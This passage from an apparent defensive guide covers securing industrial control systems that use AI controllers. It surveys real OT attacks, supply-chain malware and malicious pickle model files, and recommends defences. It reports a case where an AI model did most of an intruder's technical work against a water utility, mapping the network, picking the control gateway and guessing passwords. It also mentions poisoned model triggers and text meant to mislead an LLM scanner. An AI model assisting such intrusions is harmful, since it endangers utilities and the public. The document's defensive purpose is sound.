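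The small heating plant was one of many targets that day. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a larger plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers got in through remote-access devices that required only a password, then used default passwords to disable the control equipment. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the larger plant, intruders had been exploring the network since March, but security software blocked the malware meant to wipe the plant's computers.

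The Hacker News reports that CERT Polska attributes the campaign to a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos suspect a different group. A plant operator does not need to resolve this dispute, because either group could have used the default passwords to get in.

US federal agencies have been tracking a group they believe is affiliated with Iran since at least March 2026. Help Net Security reports that the group connects to exposed PLCs with the manufacturers' own configuration software, and has copied project files and falsified values on operators' screens. According to Infosecurity Magazine, reports emerged in early August that suspected Iranian state-backed hackers had targeted water systems in several states. The security company Forescout says that recent attacks on exposed PLCs at US water and wastewater plants disrupted operations.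 None of these accounts mentions contaminated water or destroyed equipment.

An intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed equipment. Refrigeration engineers called there in May 2026 to deal with warming cold rooms expected a mechanical fault. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that they instead found altered set points, altered safety limits and a changed password that locked them out of the central controller. The intruder had got in using remote-access software disguised as a Microsoft update. Rebuilding the system took most of a week. The safety limits offered no protection because they were evidently stored where the intruder could change them along with the other settings.

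### Whether ignorance of the process protects plants

Few attackers have damaged machinery, even though sending a command to an industrial controller is easy. Help Net Security, drawing on a review by Kaspersky, argues that most attackers don't understand the physical process being controlled. To wreck a refrigeration plant, for example, an intruder has to know that liquid refrigerant destroys compressors, and also know which valves let it in.

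Some traffic data fit this argument. Between September and November 2025, the security company Cato Networks recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read values from industrial devices at 14,426 internet addresses. Only one machine tried to change values. But attackers who lacked a motive would leave the same pattern.

The malware ZionSiphon is a better example of missing knowledge. It targeted Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, and SecurityWeek's *ZionSiphon Malware Targets ICS in Water Facilities* mentions a hidden message in it about poisoning the population. Because of an error in the check that should recognise its target, it deletes itself instead of attacking.

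Analysts disagree about how close ZionSiphon came to working. Darktrace, which published its analysis in April 2026, thinks an activated version could have raised chlorine levels and done real damage. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* rejects this because the desalination programs and files that the malware looks for do not exist. Dragos thinks a language model probably guessed their names. Making the malware work would take months of research into the process, and probably a break-in at the plant to collect information. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* calls it a mock-up or a non-functional proof of concept. Dragos' view is the most convincing because it gives the most specific reasons. If Nozomi is also right, though, the failure is weak evidence about what serious attackers can do.

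The larger problem with the argument is that many harmful attacks require very little knowledge. The attacker in Poland stopped a turbine by stopping the PLCs. In 2025, hacktivists opened the floodgates of a Norwegian dam through controls exposed to the internet, and an apparent ransomware attack closed Jaguar Land Rover's British factories for over a month. Attackers' ignorance of the process protects plants against precise or hidden sabotage of the kind Stuxnet carried out, but does much less to prevent a shutdown.

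Motive may also partly explain why these attacks are rare. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington argues that criminals want money and regard hurting people as bad for business, while states fear retaliation. This restraint could end in a war or a political crisis, and some attackers are already preparing. The same article cites a Dragos finding that several groups are mapping control loops inside plants they have entered. Ginter and colleagues add that states tend to use no more resources than an attack requires, so their past attacks probably understate their abilities. They advise plants that a state might plausibly target to build a large margin into their defenses.

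### What AI changes for attackers

AI could help attackers find and reach controllers, and it could explain to them how a process works, but the evidence for the first use is stronger.

The best-documented case is an intrusion at the water utility of Monterrey, Mexico. In January 2026, an unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* found no sign that the attacker had been interested in industrial equipment or knew much about it. While mapping the network, Claude recognised a server as a gateway to the control systems and recommended it as a target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got any further.

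Claude found the gateway within hours and pointed the attacker towards the plant, but ordinary password security was enough to stop the attempt. Dragos concludes that current models do not give attackers new abilities specific to industrial systems, but do leave defenders less time between a break-in on the office network and an attempt on the plant.

On 19 August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens PLCs, including some safety controllers. The attackers search the internet for exposed or poorly protected devices, and their scripts can read and change a PLC's memory and program. The agencies believe the attackers are studying targets and testing tools to prepare for later disruption. They also believe AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time that such tools require. The first defences they list are nevertheless familiar: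 making an inventory of the PLCs, installing security updates, taking the devices off the internet and restricting who can log in.

Forescout tested how much AI helps with a harder task. Its researchers had a working attack on one PLC model and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Claude succeeded, but only after an expert repeatedly steered it away from dead ends and helped it analyse the device's software. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in AI fees. When the researchers tried to extend the attack, Claude wrote to the wrong part of the PLC's memory and permanently disabled the device.

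Forescout accepts that the same expert might have done the work faster and more cheaply without AI. But its researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and they note that newer models such as Mythos are already finding software flaws at scale, so the result is a poor guide to how much time and money the task will take in a year. The ruined PLC also matters to defenders because an attacker who relies on AI without understanding the device may break it by accident, and the plant loses a controller whether or not the damage was intended.

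There is less evidence that AI can supply knowledge of the process, and ZionSiphon suggests that it did not give that malware's developers such knowledge. But the Gartner analyst Katell Thielemann, also quoted by TechTarget, worries that AI can take in public technical drawings and process manuals, so that any determined attacker could learn how a control loop works. This is plausible, because language models are good at explaining documents. A plant may run the same control system for decades, and its owners should not count on attackers remaining ignorant that long. They should include manuals, plant data and training simulators among the things to protect.

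### A threat model for the example tank

The table applies the method to the tank. Each row assumes that the attacker changes only the item in the first column, except the fifth row, which requires two changes.

| What the attacker alters | Access needed | Physical effect | Defence that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow command | A network connection to the PLC | With the inlet fully open, the switch trips after 7.5 minutes | PLC accepts changes only from approved machines; the switch prevents a spill |
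| PLC's operating state (stopped and locked) | A network connection and a weak or default password | If the inlet closes when the PLC stops, the tank is empty after 30 minutes | Strong passwords; offline backup and spare PLC; low-level switch for the pump |
| Level reading | The sensor's connection or the PLC's memory | A reading 2 m³ too low keeps the tank at 8 m³; one 3 m³ too low trips the switch | Second level sensor on a separate path; comparison of the level with the measured flows |
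| Model file | The computer that runs the controller, or the laptop that delivers updates | A model that keeps the inlet closed empties the tank in 30 minutes | Comparison with a known-good copy; safety limiter; low-level switch |
| Inflow command and switch setting | The PLC and the safety system's programming tool | Overflow after 10 minutes | A hard-wired switch that nobody can change over the network |
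| Training data | The historian, or copies outside the plant | The next version of the controller tolerates high levels | Protected records; tests before installation |

Forescout recommends ranking weaknesses by how easily an attacker can reach the device, how easily they can exploit it and how the attack would affect the process. By this standard, the first two rows rank highest. In 2025 and 2026, attackers repeatedly stopped exposed controllers or sent them commands, often using default passwords. These attacks required little knowledge of the process.

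The attack on the switch setting comes next. It requires more access than the other attacks in the table, but it is the only one that leads to a spill, and the Triton malware showed that attackers do target safety controllers. If the tank held something toxic, this attack would belong at the top, however unlikely it was.

Falsified readings are harder to judge. Attackers have already changed what operators see, in Natanz and more recently in the United States, but a false value on a screen does not affect a controller that reads directly from the sensor. The engineers have to find out where their controller gets its values. If it reads them from the same database as the screens, one change would give false values to both the controller and the person supervising it.

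No one has documented a case of tampering with an AI model or its training data in a plant, so expensive defences against it can wait until the exposed PLCs are off the internet. But operators need to store a known-good copy of the model and its training data right away, because a copy made after malware gets in can't be trusted.

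## Keep malicious code out of software and models

If a supplier delivers a part that contains malicious code, the copy kept as known-good will contain it too, so engineers need to check a controller's parts before they install and copy them.

Even the small example tank depends on several suppliers. One company might train the model in a simulator and save it as a file. Its program for sending set points to the PLC will probably use open-source libraries, free code packages that other people maintain. Updates then arrive for years. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that some OT devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work, in which case the model may never leave the vendor's servers.

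| Part | What an attacker could swap | Check that could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's installer | The file on the download page | The vendor's signature, or a hash obtained by a separate route |
| Open-source library | A package with a similar name, or a new version with extra code | An approved list of packages; reading values back from the PLC |
| Model file | The fitted numbers, or code that runs when the file opens | The developer's hash; a file format that cannot hold code |
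| Training simulator | The equations, or the program that solves them | A hand calculation, or the same run on a separate clean computer |
| Update | Any of these parts, after the plant has accepted the original | The original checks again, and a trial away from the live plant |
| AI in a vendor's cloud | The model on the server | Test readings with known answers, repeated regularly |

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the hash. Comparing hashes would not have exposed fast16, which changed engineering software only as Windows read it from disk, so a simulator's results need checking too. For the tank, a hand calculation of how fast the liquid rises would expose a simulator that shows it rising too slowly near the top. A cloud model is the hardest part to check, because the vendor, or an intruder at the vendor, can replace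 it without sending the plant anything. The plant can repeatedly send the model the same test readings and compare its answers, but this reveals only changes that affect those answers.

### Havex: malware in vendors' installers

In 2013 and 2014, attackers broke into the websites of three European industrial suppliers and replaced installers on them with versions that also installed Havex, a program for spying on a computer and controlling it remotely. Customers who downloaded from the vendor's own site, as they should, got the malware along with working software. The installer ran Havex as part of the normal installation, according to an F-Secure researcher quoted in Help Net Security's *Havex malware targets ICS/SCADA systems*.

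Netresec's *Full Disclosure of Havex Trojans* identifies the infected products. The Swiss company MESA Imaging offered an infected camera driver for six weeks in mid-2013. In January 2014, customers of the Belgian company eWON downloaded 250 infected copies of its remote-maintenance software in ten days. MB Connect Line, a German maker of industrial routers, had three infected files on its site from 16 to 23 April 2014. eWON and MB Connect Line sold remote access to plants, so their customers probably included people who could log in to many control systems. eWON said the malware could compromise a user's login to its service under restricted conditions.

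Havex also spread through spam and compromised websites, according to F-Secure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that three Russian intelligence officers and their co-conspirators infected more than 17,000 devices by all these routes. No court has tested that figure, which comes from an indictment, and it does not show how many infections came from installers.

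*ICS Focused Malware* (2014), by the US government's response team for industrial systems (ICS-CERT), describes malware with a component that searched the network for servers using OPC, a common standard for exchanging data between industrial programs. The component could list the names of individual readings and commands, but ICS-CERT found nothing in it that could change equipment. In tests, however, it made several common OPC programs crash intermittently, and a learned controller that gets its readings through OPC would lose them in such a crash. The names are also useful for planning an attack. For example, Stuxnet 0.5 recognised Natanz by the labels on its equipment.

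ICS-CERT advised vendors that do not sign their software to use hashes to compare the files on their public servers with the originals. At eWON, attackers uploaded a separate file and redirected the download links to it, so eWON would have had to download the installer through the same link as its customers to notice the change. Customers downloaded an average of 25 infected copies a day, so comparing that download with the original every night might have prevented about nine-tenths of the infected downloads.

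Customers can compare hashes too, if the vendor publishes them. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) points out that this fails if the attackers also change the published hash, which is easy when it is on the web page they have broken into. The laboratory considers unusual outgoing traffic much easier to notice. ICS-CERT found that most of 16 common antivirus programs detected Havex, but it ran this test after security companies had published their findings, so the result is weak evidence of whether a customer's antivirus program would have caught Havex in January 2014.

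Plants then had trouble finding out whether they were affected. ICS-CERT's public advisory did not name the three vendors. Netresec published its list in October 2014, six months after MB Connect Line removed the infected files.

### Sharp7Extend: commands that fail silently

The package Sharp7Extend looked like an extension of Sharp7, a free library for programs that communicate with Siemens PLCs. In November 2025, *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) described Sharp7Extend as the most dangerous of nine malicious packages that the security company Socket had found on NuGet, a public collection of code for Microsoft's .NET platform. Developers had downloaded the nine packages 9,488 times. The number of affected plants can't be inferred from this figure, because one developer may download a package repeatedly and never use it in production.

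Sharp7Extend contained the complete, genuine Sharp7 library, so it worked when developers tried it. It also contained code that sabotages the program using it in two ways. Until 6 June 2028, certain operations have a 20 per cent chance of crashing the program. Starting 30 to 90 minutes after the program launches, about 80 per cent of its writes to the PLC also fail while appearing to succeed.

Pandya describes the crashes and silent write failures as working together, but the crashes would often prevent the write failures from starting. At ten operations a minute, the program would crash after about 30 seconds on average, and each restart would reset the delay before writes fail. The silent failures would therefore mostly affect programs that rarely trigger the crash, perhaps only when they first connect to the PLC.

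Suppose the tank's controller uses such a program. The tank contains 6 m³, the inlet is fully open, and the controller sends an order to reduce the inflow to 0.2 m³ per minute, then repeats it every minute. The high-level switch trips after 7.5 minutes, by which time the controller has sent eight orders. The chance that all eight fail is 0.8⁸, or about one in six.

Siemens' assessment is narrower than Socket's. Siemens says the packages appear to matter only for third-party software, not yet identified, that includes them and uses an older protocol to reach Siemens PLCs. It says such software could lose its connection or fail to write data, but the PLC's own software would remain intact. Pandya warns that set points could fail to change and safety systems could fail to engage.

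The two accounts agree on what the package does. Siemens' point matters for recovery because engineers would need to replace the infected program but not the code in the PLC. However, a PLC with intact code can overfill a tank if its set point is outdated. Pandya's warning about safety systems applies only where a safety command passes through the infected program, so the tank's independent switch would still close the inlet.

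Pandya recommends verifying writes, for example by reading each value back from the PLC. This would expose Sharp7Extend quickly once the delay had passed, since the chance of ten writes in a row succeeding is about one in ten million. Reading values back would not expose a library that also falsified what it read, as Stuxnet's did. To catch such a library, the engineers would have to read the value with different software or compare the command with the measured flow.

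The other eight packages attack programs that use common databases, and start crashing them on 8 August 2027 or 29 November 2028, depending on the package. Historians and production software often store their data in such databases. Plants still have time to search for the packages before they do any damage. Siemens lists all nine by name and says Sharp7Extend was last updated on 14 August 2024, so that package was publicly available for more than a year before Socket reported it.

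### Model files that run code

Many developers save trained models with pickle, a tool built into the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the model, and Python carries them out when someone loads the file. Some of these instructions call functions by name to recreate parts of the model. An attacker can use the same kind of instruction to run operating-system commands, which start the malware as soon as an engineer loads the file, even if only to inspect it.

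Two studies have measured how common pickle files are on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found them in 44.9 per cent of popular repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *DITTO* counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while *PickleBall* included older ones, so the difference does not measure a decline. The lower figure may mean that developers of new models prefer other formats.

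Most pickle files are harmless. Qin and colleagues inspected 706 of them by hand, including all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found no malicious code. But Kellas and colleagues cite discoveries of models that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control, and a study that found the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. Neither team studied industrial controllers. A plant would face this risk if its vendor built on a public model, such as one that recognises objects in camera images, or delivered its own model as a pickle file.

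### How well scanners and safer formats work

Most scanners examine a pickle file without running it and look for suspicious functions. Restricted loaders open the file but refuse to call any function not on an approved list. Kellas and colleagues tested both kinds of tool on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Qin and colleagues reused most of that collection and expanded it to 92 malicious and 959 harmless models.

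| Tool | Type | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 10.7% | 6.3% | Kellas and colleagues |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that observes the file as it loads | 47.6% | 0% | Kellas and colleagues |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Loader with one fixed list | 0% | 37.7% | Kellas and colleagues |
| PickleBall | Loader with a list for each library | 0% | 20.2% | Kellas and colleagues |
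| PickleScan | Scanner used by Hugging Face | 0% | 28.7% | Qin and colleagues |
| Fickling | Scanner | 1.2% | 99.5% | Qin and colleagues |
| DITTO | Scanner that uses a language model | 0% | 0.7% | Qin and colleagues |

The second team's percentages exclude files that a tool could not scan. ModelScan failed to scan about a fifth of the files in the team's tests. All three older scanners also failed on seven files that researchers had built so that machine-learning software would load them but scanners would not find the code in them. Engineers should therefore reject any file that a scanner can't read.

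DITTO's results look excellent, but its developers also assembled the test collection, and the results depend on which language model judges each file. DITTO made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with the small GPT-4.1 nano. An attacker could also hide text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues describe one such attempt, which failed to mislead DITTO, but a single case is too few to rely on.

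Restricted loaders suit a plant better than they suit someone who tries out hundreds of public models. That person will soon tire of a loader that blocks a third of the harmless ones, and Kellas and colleagues found that the developers of one popular library, flair, had switched off PyTorch's loader so that their models would open. A plant installs only a few models, and its engineers can send a blocked one back to the vendor, but they need to check that the vendor's software has left the loader on. Although the loaders have a perfect record, an attacker might still find a harmful way to combine approved functions.

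Avoiding pickle is better still. The Safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the model's numbers, and independent auditors have examined its security. Converting a model to Safetensors does not remove the old pickle file, and many repositories keep both. Some developers who adapt a model also add a pickle file with their training settings.

No file format can ensure that the numbers stored in it are correct. A Safetensors file could contain a false outflow of 0.3 m³ per minute instead of the true 0.2, or a hidden trigger that the model learned from poisoned data.

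### What each check can prove

A valid signature proves that someone with the vendor's key signed exactly this file. If the Havex attackers reached only the vendors' websites and not their signing keys, customers who required a valid signature would have noticed the swap. Pandya found that the signature file in the NuGet packages was malformed, so a strict check might have blocked them too. But a signature does not show that the code is harmless, and Stuxnet's drivers had valid signatures made with stolen certificates.

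A signature also covers only the file it belongs to. In autumn 2026, Siemens confirmed that attackers were exploiting a "DLL side-loading" flaw in Siemens Software Center. In this kind of attack, the attacker puts a malicious library where a genuine program looks for one of its own. The program loads the malicious library, but the program's signature remains valid. Siemens knows of no breach of its update channels and has released a corrected version, which existing installations download when they next start.

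A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. A bill of materials for AI should also list the model, any public model it builds on, the training data and the simulator. With such a list, a plant could have searched for Sharp7Extend within minutes of Socket's announcement. The day before, Sharp7Extend would have looked like an ordinary library, because the list doesn't show what a component does. A list also wouldn't have helped much with Havex, because the product and version could look correct and the official warning named no vendors.

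Testing can show behaviour only under the conditions of the test. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, written with the FBI and the Department of Energy, recommends testing every patch on a separate system before installing it in the plant. A day-long trial of Sharp7Extend that verified each write would have found the failed writes that a 20-minute trial would have missed.

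Changing the date on the test computer can expose some malicious code that is set to activate later. With the clock set to 2029, the database packages would start crashing programs, but Sharp7Extend's malicious code would stop running, so engineers need to test with the present date as well. Neither test would find code that waits for a particular state of the industrial process, as Stuxnet did.

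Long trials also leave the plant running software with known flaws for longer. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, as with Siemens Software Center, a short trial followed by close monitoring is usually better.

CISA also recommends allow-listing, which lets only approved programs run, on engineering workstations and operator screens. This could have blocked Havex even after an engineer had started the infected installer, but only if each program needed separate approval. If approving an installer also approved everything it installed, Havex would have run.

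### What to put in the contract

A plant can carry out few of these checks without the vendor's help. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to negotiate the following:

- a detailed description of the AI features in each product
- a software bill of materials, and information about where the AI models come from and where the vendor hosts them
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action, in addition to the usual notices about security flaws
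- rules on whether the vendor may train AI on the plant's data, and on how it transmits, encrypts and stores that data
- the option to run the product on site, or without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud
- the right to switch AI features on and off under agreed conditions, with the operator in control

For cloud services, the agencies also want the contract to state who is responsible for protecting data, controlling access, responding to incidents and allowing audits.

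The cases in this section suggest also requiring the vendor to send hashes by a different route from the files, deliver models in a format that cannot hold code, and give notice before it replaces a model in its cloud. A small water utility may not be able to impose these terms on a large supplier, but suppliers' answers to these requests will still help it choose between products.

The right to switch AI off is of little use if the plant cannot run without it. The agencies recommend a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, and warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. The tank's engineers could switch off the learned controller during a quiet shift and see whether a simple control loop in the PLC keeps the volume near 6 m³. If the AI is a cloud service, they should also check that the device has stopped contacting the vendor's servers,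 because the off setting might only hide the feature and leave the connection open.

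## Stop malware moving between machines and sites

Some malicious code will get past the checks on incoming software and models. The harm it does then depends on how many other machines it can reach, and how fast. Malware can already travel by several routes in most plants, and AI adds three more, which are listed in the last rows of the table.

| Route | How malware can use it |
|---|---|
| Removable drives | A USB stick takes it to computers without a network connection, as happened with Stuxnet |
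| Project files and drawings | An engineer opens an infected file from a colleague |
| Shared engineering workstation | PLCs accept changes from this computer, so malware on it can reach every PLC it programs |
| Contractors' remote access | One infected contractor can infect several customers |
| Office network | An intruder steals an office login that also works in the plant |
| Cloud links | A vendor's server has a permanent connection to plant equipment |
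| Data flowing out for AI | The vendor's system logs in to the historian to collect data, and malware can use the same connection |
| Models flowing in | A file from outside goes to the computer that sets the valves |
| Shared model updates | One file reaches many plants, even if no network connects them |

Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Threat landscape for industrial automation systems Q2 2026* (2026) gives a rough idea of how common some of these routes are. Between April and June, Kaspersky's software blocked threats from the internet on 7.61 per cent of industrial computers, from email on 2.84 per cent, from removable drives on 0.24 per cent and from network folders on 0.02 per cent. These figures count only blocked malware, so they don't show which route works best for attackers. An isolated computer receives no email, so a USB stick may be its greatest danger despite the low average. The rate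 for removable drives also varies widely by region. In late 2025, Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, reported 0.05 per cent in Australia and New Zealand and 1.41 per cent in Africa.

The US advisory on Siemens PLCs, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, warned that a contractor's remote access can expose a plant's controllers without the owner realising it. Attacks through the office network often depend on Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages logins in many companies. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, warns that groups such as Volt Typhoon steal these logins from office networks. If the plant uses the same login system, the intruder can move straight into the plant's network.

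### NotPetya: 10,000 machines in 90 seconds

The NotPetya malware spread quickly through connected companies. It entered them on 27 June 2017 through M.E.Doc, a tax program that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) describes how attackers, believed to work for Russian military intelligence, broke into the program's developer and hid a back door in its updates. The malware demanded a ransom, but victims could not recover their data by paying.

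NotPetya exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had already patched. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including patched ones. A company that had updated nearly all its computers could therefore still lose most of them.

At the pharmaceutical company Merck, the malware infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and 20,000 within five minutes, according to the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023). Those 20,000 were almost half of the more than 40,000 machines infected in total. The shipping company Maersk needed about two hours to disconnect its global network. Staff can't react fast enough to stop malware like this, so the barriers have to be in place beforehand.

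Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa, and the infection spread from Ukraine to paralyse 17 of its 76 ports. Its IT staff had planned and budgeted for a more secure network, but the company never built it. According to Steinberg and colleagues, the improvements did not count towards IT executives' pay. NotPetya also knocked out Maersk's domain controllers, the roughly 150 servers that control who can log in to which systems. Maersk had set them up to restore one another, but this failed because all but one went down together. The one that survived, in Ghana, had been disconnected from the network by a power cut. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took nearly two months.

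*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists losses totaling about $1.8 billion for eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia. It estimates that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, mainly where they had few alternative suppliers. The figures for individual companies are less certain. For Merck, the paper lists a loss of $670 million in 2017, while Steinberg and colleagues give $870 million, and SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim* reports that Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers.

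The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute to its systems not being fully integrated. Relative to its assets, WPP lost about a twelfth as much as Maersk. This is some evidence that separating systems helps, but WPP may also have lost less because it has no ports or factories to shut down.

NotPetya attacked Windows computers, not PLCs, but Merck says the malware took production facilities offline. It could also have wiped a computer running a learned controller. If this happened at the example tank, the PLC might keep using the last set point it received. If that set point were an inflow of 0.25 m³ per minute and the outflow were 0.2 m³ per minute, the tank would fill from 6 m³ to the safety switch at 9 m³ in an hour.

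### Worms that live only in PLCs

Malware can spread through a plant without a Windows computer. *PLC-Blaster*, a talk at Black Hat Asia (2016), presented a worm that spread between Siemens S7-1200 controllers without a PC. It worked on versions 1 to 3, and the controllers' access protection stopped it.

The survey *Vulnerabilities and Attacks Against Industrial Control Systems and Critical Infrastructures* (2021) explains that the worm runs alongside the PLC's normal program without changing it. So an engineer who checked only that program could miss the worm. The worm can also stop a PLC by trapping it in an endless loop. However, the researchers assumed that someone had already brought an infected PLC into the plant.

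*Evil PLC*, from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, warns that attackers could also use a compromised PLC to infect the machines it communicates with. The security company Claroty has investigated this threat for several PLCs and their engineering software. Stuxnet's code in the PLC could not infect a laptop, but engineers shouldn't assume the same of all PLC malware.

This research covers particular devices and doesn't show that such worms are common, but the precautions take little effort. Plants can switch on access protection, check replacement PLCs before connecting them, and block programming commands from one PLC to another, because few processes need them.

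### Make an inventory of machines and connections

The first step is to list devices, software and connections, because engineers can't close a route they don't know about. The list needs to include each AI model, the computer it runs on and anything that depends on its output.

In an office, IT staff often list the devices on a network by sending test messages to every address. CISA warns that this can knock old industrial devices offline and recommends monitoring existing traffic instead. Automated tools also give incomplete results in divided networks, and installing them everywhere may cost too much, so a plant may have to start with its largest or most important parts.

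Some connections don't appear on any diagram. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a plant. The private mobile network in Poland that led attackers to a heating plant was a similar weak point. NCSC also recommends a written justification for every connection, covering its purpose, the possible consequences of a break-in and the senior person accountable. Engineers can then remove connections that nobody is willing to justify.

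### Divide the plant into zones

The international standard IEC 62443 recommends dividing a plant into zones, which are groups of machines with similar security needs. The controlled connections between zones are called conduits. A firewall on a conduit might let the historian receive readings but block commands to the PLCs.

Suppose a plant has 200 machines on a flat network, meaning a network without internal barriers. One infected laptop can reach the other 199. If the engineers divide the machines into eight zones of 25 and let each zone connect only to one relay, a separate computer that passes on approved traffic, the laptop can reach only the relay and the 24 other machines in its zone.

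This count covers the machines the malware could reach at first, not those it would infect. If the malware takes over the relay, and the relay can open connections to every zone, it can also reach the other 175 machines. A forgotten connection between the laptop's zone and another zone also puts 25 more machines within the laptop's reach, and seven badly placed connections are enough to rejoin all eight zones.

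The count also wrongly treats all machines as equal. The example tank's learned controller and PLC could share a zone because they exchange readings and set points every cycle. The high-level switch belongs outside that zone, preferably with no network connection, so that malware in the zone can't disable the switch too. CISA recommends making each zone self-sufficient, so the tank's PLC should be able to keep the level steady when the zone loses contact with the rest of the plant.

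### Make remote users go through a relay

Contractors and remote engineers should never connect directly to a PLC. CISA strongly recommends a jump host, a well-protected computer that serves as the only entrance for remote users. It sits in a buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone, between the plant and the outside. The jump host can require proof of identity beyond a password, which many old PLCs can't do, and it can record everything the visitor does.

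NCSC also recommends opening a connection only while someone needs it. Otherwise, a contractor who works on the tank for two hours a month would leave a route open for the other 728 hours or so. The relay needs frequent security updates because it is exposed to the outside and everyone's access depends on it.

Even with a relay, an intruder who controls the contractor's laptop may be able to act through the contractor's approved session, so the plant also has to limit what each visitor can change.

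### Send data out instead of letting AI reach in

A vendor can get the plant data it needs to train or monitor a model without its system logging in to the plant. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that the plant push data out to the AI system. The data can wait in a staging buffer, an intermediate store that records what passes through, before going to the business network. The AI system then has no permanent way into the plant. Sending only the necessary readings or summaries also limits what a thief could learn from the vendor's copy.

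NCSC likewise wants all connections to start inside the plant. This hides the plant from attackers who search for systems that accept outside connections, but malware can still arrive in the reply to an outgoing connection. Merck's Ukrainian server, for example, contacted the M.E.Doc update service itself and downloaded the malicious update.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, closes this gap because its hardware can send data in only one direction. If the tank's readings leave through such a gateway, an attacker who takes over the vendor's server can't send a command back through it. The gateway doesn't stop malware that arrives on USB sticks or through other connections, or malware that is already inside.

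A one-way gateway also prevents an outside AI system from controlling the tank, because a closed-loop controller has to send set points back. A cloud model can still use the outgoing readings to forecast maintenance, and someone can phone its advice to the operator. Plants that want both closed-loop AI and a one-way gateway need to run the controller inside the protected zone.

An engineer can bring new models into the plant on an encrypted drive used for nothing else, after checking the models' signatures on a separate computer. CISA recommends strictly limiting who can use such drives, regularly auditing their use and, where possible, testing the files in an isolated environment. This is slower than an automatic download, but it has the advantage that an engineer must approve each update.

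### Adapt zero trust to the plant

A zero-trust system keeps checking which user or device is asking for access and under what circumstances, even when the request comes from inside the network. Its designers assume that an intruder has already got in.

At the tank, the learned controller would have its own login, separate from any person's. It could read the level and flow and write the inflow target, but could not change the PLC's program. CISA describes such permissions for individual values in a PLC. They limit what malware can do with the controller's login, but the malware could still set the inflow to the full 0.6 m³ per minute, because the controller has to be able to write that value.

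CISA calls the blanket use of office zero-trust tools in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible". The table lists common office-IT measures that CISA considers risky or unsuitable without changes.

| Office-IT measure | Problem in a plant | What CISA recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Active scanning of all devices | Can knock old devices offline | Listening to traffic; active scans only with built-in industrial protocols or on newer equipment |
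| Installing patches routinely | May require stopping the process | Using maintenance windows, but patching remote-access systems more often |
| Encrypting all traffic | Can delay urgent messages | Signing messages; encrypting traffic that enters or leaves the control network |
| Security software on every device, linked to a vendor's cloud | Old devices may not run it, warranties may forbid it and isolated networks can't reach the cloud | A server in the buffer network that passes on updates; monitoring small devices for unexpected changes |
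| One Active Directory for office and plant | A stolen office login can open the plant | Separate login systems |
| Strict lockouts | An operator may need access in an emergency | Emergency accounts that expire quickly and leave a full record |
| Isolating an infected system immediately | Can stop production or create a hazard | Deciding with operators in advance what to disconnect, and when |

### Release model updates in stages

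Zones do little against a bad model update, because it arrives through a connection that every plant permits. Suppose ten plants each have a tank like the one in the example and use the same learned controller. An attacker alters the vendor's next update so that the controller keeps the inlet closed. If all ten plants install the update at the same time, their tanks will be empty 30 minutes later.

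In a staged rollout, one plant installs the update first, then three more, then the last six. If the fault appears immediately, only the first plant's tank runs empty. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing AI on dedicated test equipment, then on more realistic systems outside production, and finally in the live plant. A staged rollout continues this sequence across plants.

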